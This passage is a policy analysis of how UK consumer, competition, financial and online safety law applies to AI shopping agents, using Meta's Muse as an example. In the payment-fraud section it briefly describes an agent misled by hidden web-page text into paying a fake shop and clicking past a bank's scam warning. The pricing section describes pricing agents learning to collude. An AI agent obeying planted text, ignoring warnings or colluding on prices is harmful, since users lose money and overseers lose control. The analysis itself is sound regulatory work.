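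Terms that let the company change the product are also more important for agents than for most software. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a trader alter the contract without a valid reason stated in the contract. A maker will need to update its agent, often quickly, to fix security flaws. That need would not justify using a clause about "improvements", which the user once accepted, to give the agent a new power to spend money.

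### The terms Meta changed for Muse

Before the launch, the CMA discussed with Meta whether Meta's terms reflected consumers' statutory rights and whether Meta would offer Muse in a way that complied with consumer law more generally. Meta then changed its terms, in the CMA's words, "to make them fairer for consumers".

The CMA did not publish the old or the new wording. It did not say whether it thought the original terms were unlawful, or whether it had asked for anything that Meta refused. Comparing Muse's British terms with its American ones will not show which differences came from the CMA, because Meta would have had to adapt the terms to British law anyway.

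One clue is the CMA's advice, in the same statement, that a supplier's terms must not surprise people about who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. The CMA could have been thinking of Meta's clause on users' responsibility, but it addressed the advice to every supplier.

The CMA did not approve Muse and was still in talks with Meta at launch. Radar Digital wrote in its article's page title that the CMA "required" the changes, but in the headline that Meta revised its terms "in talks with regulator". The headline is closer to what the CMA said. The CMA may have pressed Meta hard in private, but it announced no order and no finding that Meta had broken the law.

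The CMA handled the mattress company Emma Sleep differently. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Emma Sleep admitted in a May 2026 settlement, endorsed by the High Court, that it had broken consumer law with misleading countdown timers and false claims about discounts and high demand. The company gave binding undertakings, and the details of what it did wrong are public.

Early talks have an advantage over this, since Meta changed its terms before any British customer had signed up, whereas Emma Sleep's customers had already seen the false claims. But other makers of agents can learn very little from the Muse case, and they might copy the clauses that Meta has just removed. The CMA could fix this by publishing a short note on the types of term it considers unfair in an agent's contract, without naming Meta.

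### Shops that keep agents out

Consumer law deals with what an agent does with the offers it finds. The offers it can find depend on the shops, and some don't want agents as customers. Amazon reportedly keeps agents off its main site, while Walmart allows them.

When a shop blocks agents, a buyer can pay more even if their agent is loyal. Suppose a third shop sells the same dehumidifier for £295 but does not admit agents. An agent that takes no commission will still recommend the £310 model, and its user will pay £15 more than necessary. If the agent calls this "the cheapest available", it also misleads the user, who may not know that it never checked the third shop.

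Amazon set out some of its reasons in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that could shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them. It also said Comet put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse for them. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing people adverts.

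Both companies have a point. Shops have to detect fraud, stop bots from buying up scarce stock and keep their websites running, all of which is harder when software is disguised as a person. If an agent orders the wrong size, the shop pays to process the return and may get the bad review. It seems fair to expect agents to identify themselves as software, but once they do, a shop can block them for any reason, including a purely commercial one.

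The commercial reasons are strong. Amazon earned more than $50 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for a better position in its search results. Shopping agents in experiments tended to avoid sponsored products, and agents don't buy on impulse. A shop may also fear that agents will compare it on price alone, so that it gains nothing from good advice or a pleasant website. These worries are understandable, but customers might prefer shopping without the adverts.

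In UK law, a shop can generally choose whom it deals with, but the Competition Act 1998 restricts that freedom in two main ways. Chapter I prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, so several large retailers could not safely agree to boycott Muse. Chapter II prohibits a business from abusing a dominant position. A dominant shop that blocked every outside agent while promoting its own might have to justify this, but the CMA would first have to prove that the shop was dominant, and courts have been reluctant to make even dominant companies deal with rivals. Most British retailers can decide on commercial grounds whether to deal with outside agents.

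### Partnerships and control of the customer

Meta has instead partnered with fourteen retail and travel companies in Britain. A partnership can solve many of the problems that lead shops to block agents. The shop knows which orders come from the agent and can supply accurate prices and stock levels, and the user is less likely to end up on a fake website.

The agent may also leave out shops that have no deal. A small dehumidifier specialist with the best price in the country gains little from a popular agent that looks first, or only, at large chains. Businesses often make exclusive or preferential deals without breaking competition law, but the risk grows with the agent's market power, because shops that lose access to its users may have no other good way to reach them. The law firm Bristows says AI agents' decisions about ranking, access and discounts could raise competition concerns,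 particularly if they shut out rivals or reinforce a dominant position.

A powerful agent could also raise its commission. An increase from 5% to 15% would raise the shop's payment on the £340 dehumidifier from £17 to £51, and the shop would probably try to recover some of this through higher prices. It might charge less on its own website, unless the agent's maker had made it promise not to offer lower prices elsewhere than through the agent. In 2020 the CMA fined the price comparison site ComparetheMarket £17.9 million for imposing such promises on home insurers, but a tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because the CMA had not proved that they harmed competition. Agents could lead to the same dispute in many more markets.

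On 30 October, the day of the regulators' joint statement, the CMA (2026) opened a competition investigation into Meta's commercial terms for businesses that use its platforms. The investigation is not about Muse. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026), the terms could let Meta collect content from the websites of publishers and other businesses and use it to develop its own products, including AI features. Meta had planned to revise the terms on 20 November but put the revision on hold.

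The CMA will decide whether Meta is dominant in any relevant UK market and, if so, whether it has abused that position by imposing unfair terms on businesses that rely on it to reach customers. It has made no finding. The investigation is separate from the talks about Muse's consumer terms, but the decision on dominance could affect Muse's partners. A shop that depends on Facebook and Instagram for its customers may find it hard to turn down Meta's agent or negotiate the commission.

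Users can also become dependent on an agent. After a year, it may have a record of someone's shoe size, which airlines they hate and what they usually spend on birthday presents. A rival without this information will seem worse at first, even if it is the better product. *Agentic AI and consumers* treats the ability to move data, including an agent's "memory", as a condition for competition. The right to data portability under the UK GDPR helps only partly, because it covers information that people have provided but not what a company has inferred from it. Those inferences may be the most useful part of an agent's memory.

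The CMA may be able to act before anyone breaks the law. It can investigate a whole market and impose remedies, or use its powers over companies with strategic market status. *AI and consumer markets*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the CMA is assessing whether both kinds of power could apply to agents. In October 2025 the CMA gave strategic market status to Google in general search, and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The mobile designations might matter to an agent that needs access to a phone's features on the same terms as Apple's or Google's own assistant. None of these designations covers Meta.

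### Pricing agents that stop competing

Shops can also use agents, including to set prices. The DRCF warned in March that such agents might keep prices high without anyone telling them to, mostly because they react so quickly.

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20. Both charge £30 and share 100 buyers a day, so each earns £500 a day. If one cuts its price to £28, it wins all 100 buyers and earns £800 a day until the other responds. If the rival takes a week to respond, the cut is worth making. If the rival's software matches the cut within five minutes, each shop soon sells 50 kettles a day at £28 and earns £400. An agent that tries this a few times may learn to leave the price at £30.

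In its March blog post, the CMA sets out four ways in which pricing software can lead to collusion:

- Rivals agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. The CMA found in 2016 that two sellers of posters on Amazon had done this.
- Rivals use the same software supplier, which passes confidential information between them or uses it to recommend prices to both.
- Each business uses software that reacts predictably to the other's prices, so that neither expects to gain from a cut.
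- Advanced AI systems learn to coordinate when told only to maximise profit.

The first is plainly illegal, and the second can be. On 2 March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. CoStar is under investigation too. A personal agent's maker could be in a similar position if it sees confidential offers from many competing shops. It would have to keep each shop's plans from the others and out of any pricing advice it sells.

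The other two are harder for the law to reach. Chapter I applies to an agreement or a "concerted practice", and two programs that have each learned not to cut prices may have neither. The CMA says it can use a market investigation to deal with coordination without proving that the businesses had any understanding, and could, for example, change how the market works. But market investigations usually take more than a year, and the shops would not face fines for past conduct.

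The evidence that this will happen in real markets is mixed. Fish and colleagues, whom the CMA cites, saw such coordination in simulations, but the result varied with the agents' instructions. A few studies have looked at real markets, including one of German petrol stations, but they concern older kinds of pricing software. The CMA says researchers have reached no overall consensus. It also cites Keppo and colleagues, who found that collusion became less likely as the number and variety of agents increased.

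Personal agents might help buyers. Most people will not check twenty shops for a kettle, but an agent can, so a shop that cuts its price will win more customers before its rivals react. However, an agent that negotiates could weaken its user's position. If it tells a shop's agent that the user will pay up to £350 for a dehumidifier, the shop has little reason to offer it for £310.

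## Financial rules: when an agent's maker needs permission, and who bears a loss

An agent that buys a £310 dehumidifier with its user's own money raises few questions for the FCA. If the agent offers a loan to spread the cost over a year, its maker may be committing a criminal offence without the FCA's authorisation.

Regulators use the term "perimeter" for the activities that need authorisation. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company generally needs permission to carry on a listed activity, such as giving advice, for a listed product, such as a mortgage, if it does so "by way of business". *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in consumer finance for the FCA's board, explains "by way of business" as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. Separate regulations on payments work in a similar way. Parliament and the Treasury decide where the perimeter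 lies, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

### Taking an agent across the perimeter

Suppose a woman asks her agent to explain how a stocks and shares ISA works. This is ordinary information, and the agent's maker needs no permission to provide it. But if the agent then invites her to open an account with a particular investment firm, the invitation is probably a financial promotion, which an authorised firm generally has to make or approve.

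She then asks for a comparison of savings rates. A list of rates is still only information. But if the agent reads her balances at several banks to work out how much she could move, its maker may be providing an "account information service", for which it must register with the FCA. A comparison that leads to a sale can also need permission. Insurance comparison websites, for example, need authorisation because they help arrange the policies they list.

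Her next question is which product to choose. Mills distinguishes regulated advice, a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, from guidance, which gives information or narrows the options. Whether the agent's maker needs permission also depends on the type of product. An unauthorised company's agent can generally recommend an ordinary savings account, but probably not a particular investment fund. Advice on how to clear her card debt may also need authorisation, as "debt counselling". People move between these subjects in a single conversation, and an agent that knows someone's salary and debts will tend to tailor its answers to them unless its maker prevents this.

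The boiler costs more than she wants to take from her savings, so the agent finds her a lender. Introducing a borrower to a lender is credit broking, even if the agent never fills in the application. A maker that earns commission from the lender will struggle to argue that it is not doing this by way of business.

Whether the agent's maker needs permission depends on how the agent pays the installer's deposit. If the agent enters her saved card details on the installer's website, its maker may not be providing a payment service. If it instructs her bank to send the money, its maker is probably providing a "payment initiation service", which needs authorisation. A maker that holds customers' money in its own wallet will usually need permission to issue electronic money, or a partner that has it.

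Finally, she tells the agent to invest £100 a month. Buying a fund she has chosen probably counts as arranging or dealing in investments. If the agent chooses the funds and trades them within limits she has set, this looks like managing investments, which people normally pay an authorised portfolio manager to do. The maker would almost certainly need authorisation to offer this, unless an authorised firm did the regulated work.

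A company can need permission before any money moves. Albu reports that the activities the FCA listed on 24 November include financial promotions and advice as well as payment services and credit broking. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, instead draws the line for needing permission at the point where an agent starts acting.

The FCA also warned companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. The payment regulations have an exclusion for technical services, which covers companies that process data or run systems for payment firms and never hold the money. But the exclusion expressly does not cover payment initiation or account information services. Whether a company needs the FCA's permission therefore depends on what its product does. Meta launched Muse in the UK without access to bank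 accounts, which suggests that its lawyers read the rules similarly.

The FCA expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, and to back them with safeguards. A disclaimer does not change whether something counts as advice. If the agent tells the woman to put £5,000 into a named fund because she is 34 and has no dependants, adding "this is not financial advice" probably makes little difference.

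### The Mills Review

The hardest cases are general-purpose tools that influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. They were a major concern of the Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, drew on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey. About 26% of people said they trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realised that they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice was wrong.

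Mills did not want to keep people away from these tools. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. An agent that moved some of that money could do a lot of good. One in five adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them, and most of the demand is in difficult areas such as debt, pensions and investments.

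However, banks and advisers told Mills that regulation stops them from giving the personalised help that an unregulated chatbot can offer, which is a fair complaint. The FCA has introduced "targeted support", which lets authorised firms make suggestions to groups of similar customers, but a chatbot can respond to one person's circumstances. If the chatbot's maker then earns money from referrals or paid placement, it may be doing much the same business as a regulated firm, but with fewer obligations.

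Mills concluded that the current framework is basically sound, and recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the use of general-purpose AI models outside the perimeter. The review would look at how people use these models for things such as savings, mortgages and debt, and how the "by way of business" test applies to a tool with many other uses. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills wanted this finished within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. The FCA's November page explains the existing perimeter but leaves open whether it is in the right place.

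One tool Mills mentions is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to become fully authorised. This could suit general-purpose agents. Their makers might, for example, have to disclose commissions on financial products and correct known errors without meeting all the requirements for a bank or an adviser.

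Mills separates "agentic payments", where an agent pays for something like a train ticket, from "agentic finance", where it also manages someone's savings, insurance and debts. Agentic finance needs much more supporting infrastructure. An agent can currently contact a bank without a verified identity, and the bank may have no way to tell it from an impostor. The UK has no register of companies that operate agents and no standard way for a customer to delegate financial decisions to one.

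The Review therefore recommends a framework for "mandates", which are instructions that the customer can withdraw and that set out what an agent may do, up to what limit and for how long. Mills prefers to develop these standards through the FCA's existing work on open finance, which would let customers share data from savings, pensions and insurance as they already can from current accounts. The Review admits that agents may spread before these standards are ready. Mills also considers a standard for the whole economy, perhaps developed through the DRCF, but thinks this may go beyond the FCA's powers. Such a standard would be useful for personal agents, because a customer who asks for a holiday wants the same agent to arrange flights and travel insurance.

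The FCA also has its AI Lab, where firms can develop and test products. Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, said in a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, that the Lab had recently added an "Agentic Academy". Rathi also described the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data and computing power for experiments. Mills wants the Lab to build the FCA's own ability to assess AI models, so that the regulator does not have to rely on what their makers report, but the Lab would not certify models as safe.

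In November the FCA added plans for an Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, policymakers and technology providers. It had not set a date at the time, though companies could register their interest. None of this replaces authorisation, but a start-up that is unsure whether its agent is a credit broker would be wise to ask before it has customers.

### What banks owe customers who use agents

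Regulated firms have a different problem, because their customers may start using agents even if the firms object. The regulators told ministers that firms' duties to those customers stay the same, and this affects at least four sets of rules.

Under the Consumer Duty, a firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial goals. It is unclear how a bank should do this when a customer's agent reads its messages. Suppose a savings account pays 5% for six months and 1% afterwards. A bank can show both rates in large type for a person, but an agent may pass on only the 5%. The bank probably can't control this, but it can present the terms in a form that agents are likely to read correctly, and send important warnings directly to the customer.

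Mills expects the Duty to become harder to apply as agents make thousands of small decisions, because consenting once at the start may not be enough. According to Albu, the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it has permission to do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

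Senior managers also remain personally responsible for defined parts of the firm, and the FCA can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their part. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that these obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. They apply whether the firm builds or buys its AI. A senior manager at a bank would not normally be responsible for a mistake inside a customer's own agent, but could have to explain why the bank let unknown agents make payments with no limits.

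What counts as "reasonable steps" with AI is less clear. No firm told Mills that the accountability system should change, but firms wanted to know how to comply with it. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Review, notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA for practical guidance on this by the end of 2026. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) has since given examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing work.

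Customer authentication is a more immediate problem. Under the rules on "strong customer authentication", a bank usually has to check two different things, such as a password and possession of a phone, when someone pays electronically or logs in to their account. This works well enough if an agent prepares a payment and the customer approves it in the banking app, but not if the agent is supposed to pay while the customer is asleep. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the requirements suit payments that people start, and fit poorly with agents making several payments for them.

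A customer could get the agent past this check by giving it her password and access to her phone, but that would defeat the check's purpose. Variable recurring payments are a better model because they let a customer authenticate once and set limits for later payments from a bank account. An agent that buys from many sellers would need a broader version that limits the kinds of seller as well as the amounts.

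The government has decided to revoke the authentication requirements in the regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible ones, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Banks can now delay a payment for up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud. This could be useful with agents because it gives the bank time to reach a person.

Operational resilience is the last of the four. Banks have to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. Agents could test these limits in ways that customers rarely do. If a million people's agents each moved £2,000 to a better savings rate on the same morning, £2 billion would leave one group of banks. Mills thinks such constant movement could change how banks price savings accounts. Many agents may also depend on the same few AI models, so one fault could affect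 customers of several banks at once. The FCA has told firms to consider the resilience of their commercial partners as well as their own systems.

### A £900 payment to a fake shop

Payment fraud cost people in the UK almost £1.3 billion in 2025, according to industry figures that Rathi quoted, and agents could give fraudsters another way to commit it. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes how fraudsters set up copies of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website after the company went into administration in January 2026. By June, ChatGPT was including some of the copies in answers to people looking for shoes, though those people still had to decide whether to pay.

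Suppose a man asks his agent to buy a particular laptop for no more than £1,000, from any shop, and tells it to go ahead without asking him again. The agent finds the laptop for £900 at a convincing fake shop and pays, but the laptop never arrives.

He would do best if the payment was unauthorised, because his bank would normally have to refund all £900 by the end of the next business day. Banks can sometimes deduct £35 after someone misuses a lost or stolen card, but generally not for an online purchase. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. RUSI points out that customers can consent in advance instead of approving each payment. This man let the agent choose any shop, so the bank has a strong argument that he authorised the payment.

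His argument would be stronger if he had told the agent to buy only from a named retailer and hidden text on a web page had sent the money elsewhere. It isn't obvious that permission to pay one shop covers paying a criminal pretending to be that shop. RUSI makes the same point about a small business whose agent pays a false invoice. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, but the best evidence may be in the agent maker's logs, which neither the bank nor the customer controls.

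If the payment was authorised, the result depends on how the agent paid:

| How the agent paid | Main refund rule | What he probably gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act | £900 |
| Debit card | Chargeback, under the card scheme's rules | £900, but with no legal right to it |
| Bank transfer | Compulsory refunds for authorised push payment fraud | £800 to £900 if the rules cover a deceived agent; perhaps nothing if they do not |
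| Wallet that charges a saved card | The card's rules, if the wallet does not break the link with the seller | Up to £900 |
| Wallet with its own balance | Depends on how the money leaves the wallet | Anything from nothing to £900 |

**Cards.** Under Section 75, a credit card company is jointly responsible with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the product. It covers items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, with no excess. It should make little difference that the shop deceived an agent rather than the customer, because the customer can rely on the fact that he paid for a laptop and did not get one.

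He may still lose Section 75 protection if another company comes between the card and the shop, because the section generally requires a link between the cardholder, the card company and the seller. That link may be broken if the agent's maker charges his credit card and then pays the shop from its own account. Whether a single-use virtual card also breaks the link probably depends on who issues it and how the customer funds it.

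Section 75 does not cover debit card payments. His bank can try to reverse the payment through chargeback, usually within 120 days, but chargeback is a process run by Visa, Mastercard and other card schemes rather than a statutory right. A fake shop is unlikely to contest the claim effectively, so he has a good chance of recovering the full £900.

**Bank transfers.** Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money between UK accounts. The maximum was initially £85,000 per claim, and a bank can deduct an excess of up to £100 unless the customer's vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist. The bank normally has five business days to pay, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If these rules apply, the man gets back at least £800.

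It is not clear that the refund rules cover this payment. RUSI quotes the definition, which requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer". Here the fraudster deceived software, and the consumer never saw the shop. RUSI worries that the payment could fall outside both refund rules, one because it counts as authorised and the other because no human was deceived. On a strict reading, the consumer could lose all £900.

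A broader reading seems fairer. The man intended to pay for a laptop and instead paid a criminal, which is the kind of loss the rules are meant to cover. We would usually say someone had been deceived even if they had found the shop through a search engine. If his bank refused to refund him, he could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides cases on what is fair and reasonable and so might give less weight to the exact wording of the rules. But he can't count on a refund until the ombudsman, a court or the regulator settles the point.

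An approval prompt might make it much easier for him to get his money back, even if it did little to prevent the fraud. If he had looked at the fake shop's name and tapped "approve", the fraudster would have deceived a person, and the definition would fit much better.

It is also unclear who bears the loss when an agent ignores a bank's warning. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning that the payment was probably a scam. If the agent received the warning and clicked past it, the customer may never have known about it. Calling that gross negligence would be harsh, unless the customer had told the agent to ignore warnings. A sensible bank would send the warning to the customer's phone.

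Some wallets pass on the details of a saved card, in which case the rules for that card usually apply. Others hold a balance of electronic money. If he topped up the balance with a credit card, Section 75 probably won't help, because the card paid for the top-up and not the laptop. The rules on bank-transfer fraud may apply if the wallet sends the money through the ordinary bank payment system, though there is the same doubt about whether they cover deceived software. Those rules do not cover transfers between users within the same wallet company.

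Some wallets hold stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. Stablecoins appeal to makers of agents because software can send them quickly at any hour. Most of the protections for cards and bank transfers do not apply to them, and the payment is very hard to reverse, so the man would probably recover nothing. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from wallets that agents control, and what liabilities they might take on if they do.

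### The maker's share of the loss

None of these rules makes the agent's maker pay. The man could argue that the maker broke its contract with him by failing to use reasonable care and skill. That might succeed if the agent had ignored obvious signs of fraud, but even a well-made agent will sometimes be fooled. He could sue in the small claims court, though many people wouldn't for £900. If the maker was authorised and the complaint concerned its regulated services, he could go to the ombudsman for free, which is one practical reason for customers to care about the perimeter.

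Pinsent Masons says it is unclear who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, invents something or is deceived by a fraudster. Banks do not want to pay for the failures of software they did not build. In October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers about "rogue agents" and a "liability transfer". Mills predicts that a bank which cannot tell who would bear a loss will protect itself by making the customer confirm every step. This would remove much of the convenience of an agent, though one extra confirmation seems reasonable for a £900 payment to an unfamiliar shop.

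There is a good case for having the agent's maker bear part of the loss. Banks that receive fraudulent transfers now pay half of each refund, partly to give them a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. The maker is best placed to stop its agent from trusting fake shops, and bearing part of the loss would give it a similar reason to try. But it is hard to decide how much the maker should pay when the agent behaved reasonably. A maker might also respond by blocking small, unfamiliar shops, most of which are honest.

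Some companies are offering protection voluntarily. *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, an article from an industry body called the Payments Association, says that in April 2026 American Express launched the first protection for purchases made by agents across a whole card scheme. Voluntary protection can be introduced sooner than legislation, but it covers only the customers of companies that offer it.

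The government and the FCA know that the payment rules need attention. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether regulation needed to change to support payments by agents. Payment Expert (2026), a trade news site, called this the FCA's most concrete commitment on the subject so far. In July the Treasury opened a wider review, the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the Treasury specifically asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments should change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, as the law firm Linklaters noted.

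New rules on consent could settle whether the man authorised his £900 payment. They would not necessarily help with a bank transfer that he did authorise, because the phrase "deceive a consumer" comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's separate refund rules. The UK government's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* proposes abolishing that regulator and giving its functions to the FCA. If that happens, the FCA will decide both which makers of agents need authorisation and whether a deceived agent counts as a deceived consumer.

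## Online safety and telecoms rules

The man whose agent paid £900 to a fake laptop shop might also ask why the agent's maker didn't stop it from buying there. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom make only certain kinds of online service protect their users from fraud, and many agents are hard to classify. Ofcom has much clearer powers over phone and broadband companies, some of whose customers already use AI to manage their contracts.

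### When the Online Safety Act covers an agent

The Act has no category for agents or chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. Many standalone chatbots fall outside all three, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026).

User-to-user services show people content that other users post. A search service includes a search engine. Under the Act, this can be anything that searches more than one website or database, even if it covers only a dozen shops.

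The service must also have links with the UK, such as a significant number of UK users, and must not be exempt. Exempt services include ordinary email and text messaging, and tools that a business provides only for its own staff.

A price-comparison agent that looks for a tent on ten retailers' websites and shows the user the best three probably counts as a search service. If the retailers instead send their prices to the agent's maker, which puts them all in one database, the maker could argue that the agent searches only that database, although the user would see the same three tents. Ofcom might well reject this argument, since the database exists only to bring many shops together.

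An email assistant that sorts an inbox and drafts replies is probably outside the Act. It searches one mailbox, and nobody else comes across content on it, because the replies go out through an email service. Parliament seems unlikely to have meant to regulate people looking through their own files, even if an assistant that also searches the user's cloud storage could, on a very literal reading, be said to search two databases. The position changes if the assistant also checks senders' companies on the web, which would be a natural feature to add.

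How the Act applies to an agent inside a messaging app depends partly on who sees the agent's messages. The app is normally a user-to-user service, and Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* confirms that these services include internet messaging. If the agent replies only to the person who asked, no other user sees the reply, so the private chat probably isn't user-to-user content. If the agent sends a message to a group, other users see it. The Act treats content a user shares through an automated tool as that user's content, so the app's provider has much the same duties as if the user had typed the message.

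Ofcom opened two investigations involving AI in January 2026, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. One was into X, over sexualised images made with its built-in chatbot, Grok. The other was into Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com. People could share Grok's images on X, which is plainly a user-to-user service. Ofcom would have a weaker case against an agent that keeps its output private.

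Muse does some of what each of the three agents does. It compares products, reads email and works inside WhatsApp. Meta therefore has to consider each function separately, and Muse's classification may change when Meta adds another. Ofcom does not appear to have announced how it classifies Muse.

### What a search service must do about fraud

If an agent is a search service, its provider must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, keep that assessment up to date, and carry out a further one before making any significant change to the service. The joint letter asked firms to reassess agents when they change, which the Online Safety Act already requires for the services it covers.

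Ofcom has begun to enforce this duty against Meta. On 6 October 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a new feature, before launching it (Ofcom, 2026). Instagram is a user-to-user service, but the duty to assess changes in advance applies to search services too. The duty could matter for Muse even if Muse is not a search service, because putting an agent inside WhatsApp may be a significant change to WhatsApp.

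The provider must then use proportionate systems to minimise the risk of users encountering the most serious illegal content, which the Act calls "priority" content. This includes fraud and financial promotions that break the FCA's rules. The DRCF's *Untangling the regulatory landscape* sums up online platforms' fraud duties as assessing and reducing the risk, removing fraudulent content when someone identifies or reports it, and following Ofcom's codes of practice. A search provider cannot take a fake shop off the internet, but it can remove the shop from its results. It must also give people a way to report illegal content and to complain.

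For an agent, this might mean checking shops against lists of known scams, treating very new websites with suspicion, and acting quickly when a user reports that a parcel never came. A provider with sensible systems will not breach the duty just because a fake shop gets through.

The duty fits less well when an agent does more on its own. It covers content that users may encounter in or through search results, which the Act defines as content presented to the user. An agent that lists three shops with links is clearly presenting results, but if it buys the laptop and reports that it is on its way, it arguably presents none. Its maker could then argue that the user never encountered the fake shop. The bank-transfer refund rules raise a similar doubt, because there too the fraudster deceived software. The Act's wording leaves room to argue that the agent that takes the most decisions for its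 user carries the weakest duty to protect them, which would be an odd result.

Commission causes another difficulty because the ordinary search duties do not cover paid adverts. If a shop pays to appear among an agent's recommendations, the agent's maker might claim that the recommendation is an advert. The Act has separate duties on fraudulent adverts, but only for the largest services. In June, Ofcom (2026) said in its yearly AI strategy that it would publish a draft code on fraudulent adverts that summer.

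Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but it cannot order the provider to repay the £900. The Act also has little to do with whether the agent picked a good laptop, since the CMA handles misleading prices and hidden commissions.

### Muse's age limit and children

Muse's minimum age of 18 does not by itself free Meta from the Act's duties towards children.

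Every user-to-user or search provider must assess whether children are likely to use its service. It can conclude that children cannot access the service only if its age checks normally keep them out. Under the Act, asking people to enter a date of birth or tick a box does not count as an age check. A provider without proper checks must consider whether a significant number of children use the service or whether it is likely to attract them. If either is true, the duties to protect children apply, whatever age limit the terms and conditions set.

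A search service in that position must assess the risks to children and minimise the chance of their finding harmful content, such as pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Although much of this has little to do with shopping, a general-purpose agent that searches the web will also answer a fourteen-year-old's question about losing weight.

Children would probably be interested in Muse. On the morning Muse launched in the UK, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with about two thirds of adults. Both groups also use them for companionship. The research covers chatbots in general and does not measure how many children have tried Muse. But Muse has a name, an avatar and a chat window, and it is available in WhatsApp, which British children can join at 13.

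So Muse's legal position depends on how well Meta enforces the age limit. If Meta uses an effective age check, it can probably treat Muse as a service that children cannot access. If it relies on the age people gave when they opened an account, it may owe children protections that it did not design Muse to provide. Age checks also collect personal data, sometimes including a face scan or an identity document. On 25 March 2026, Ofcom and the ICO issued joint guidance on age checks, which Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications and Information Commissioner's Office adopted joint statement* describes as risk-based and neutral between technologies.

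Age checks will soon be more common anyway. On 15 June 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced measures including a ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s. The announcement followed a consultation that received more than 116,000 responses (Kendall, *June progress statement* to Ofcom, 2026). Some of the measures will take effect from spring 2027 (Ofcom, *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA*, 2026).

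### Bringing more chatbots under the Act

The government has also accepted that the Act leaves out too many chatbots. In February 2026, after the scandal over Grok's images, it said it would require all AI chatbot providers to comply with the duties on illegal content. Parliament has since passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which changes the online safety regime. On 16 June, Griffiths (2026) told the government in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* that Ofcom was already working on those changes.

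Much of the detail still depends on secondary legislation, the regulations that ministers make under an Act. In its June strategy, Ofcom said it was helping the government with regulations that would give Ofcom new powers to protect users from harm linked to AI services. It described the duties and powers as "potential". A company launching an agent in November 2026 therefore had to work mainly with the three existing categories, which might soon change.

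A wider regime could settle some borderline cases. If every chatbot provider had duties on illegal content, it would matter much less whether an email assistant searched one database or two. It is less clear how far this would help with fraud. A scandal over illegal AI-generated material prompted the change, but in a fake-shop fraud a criminal builds the shop and the agent only finds it. New rules about what a chatbot produces might not cover what an agent reads or where it spends money.

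### Telecoms customers who use AI

Ofcom also regulates telecoms, and its telecoms rules apply however an agent is classified. Phone and broadband companies must follow its General Conditions, which cover areas including contracts, switching and complaints. The regulators told ministers in November that these companies owe the same duties to a customer who uses an agent.

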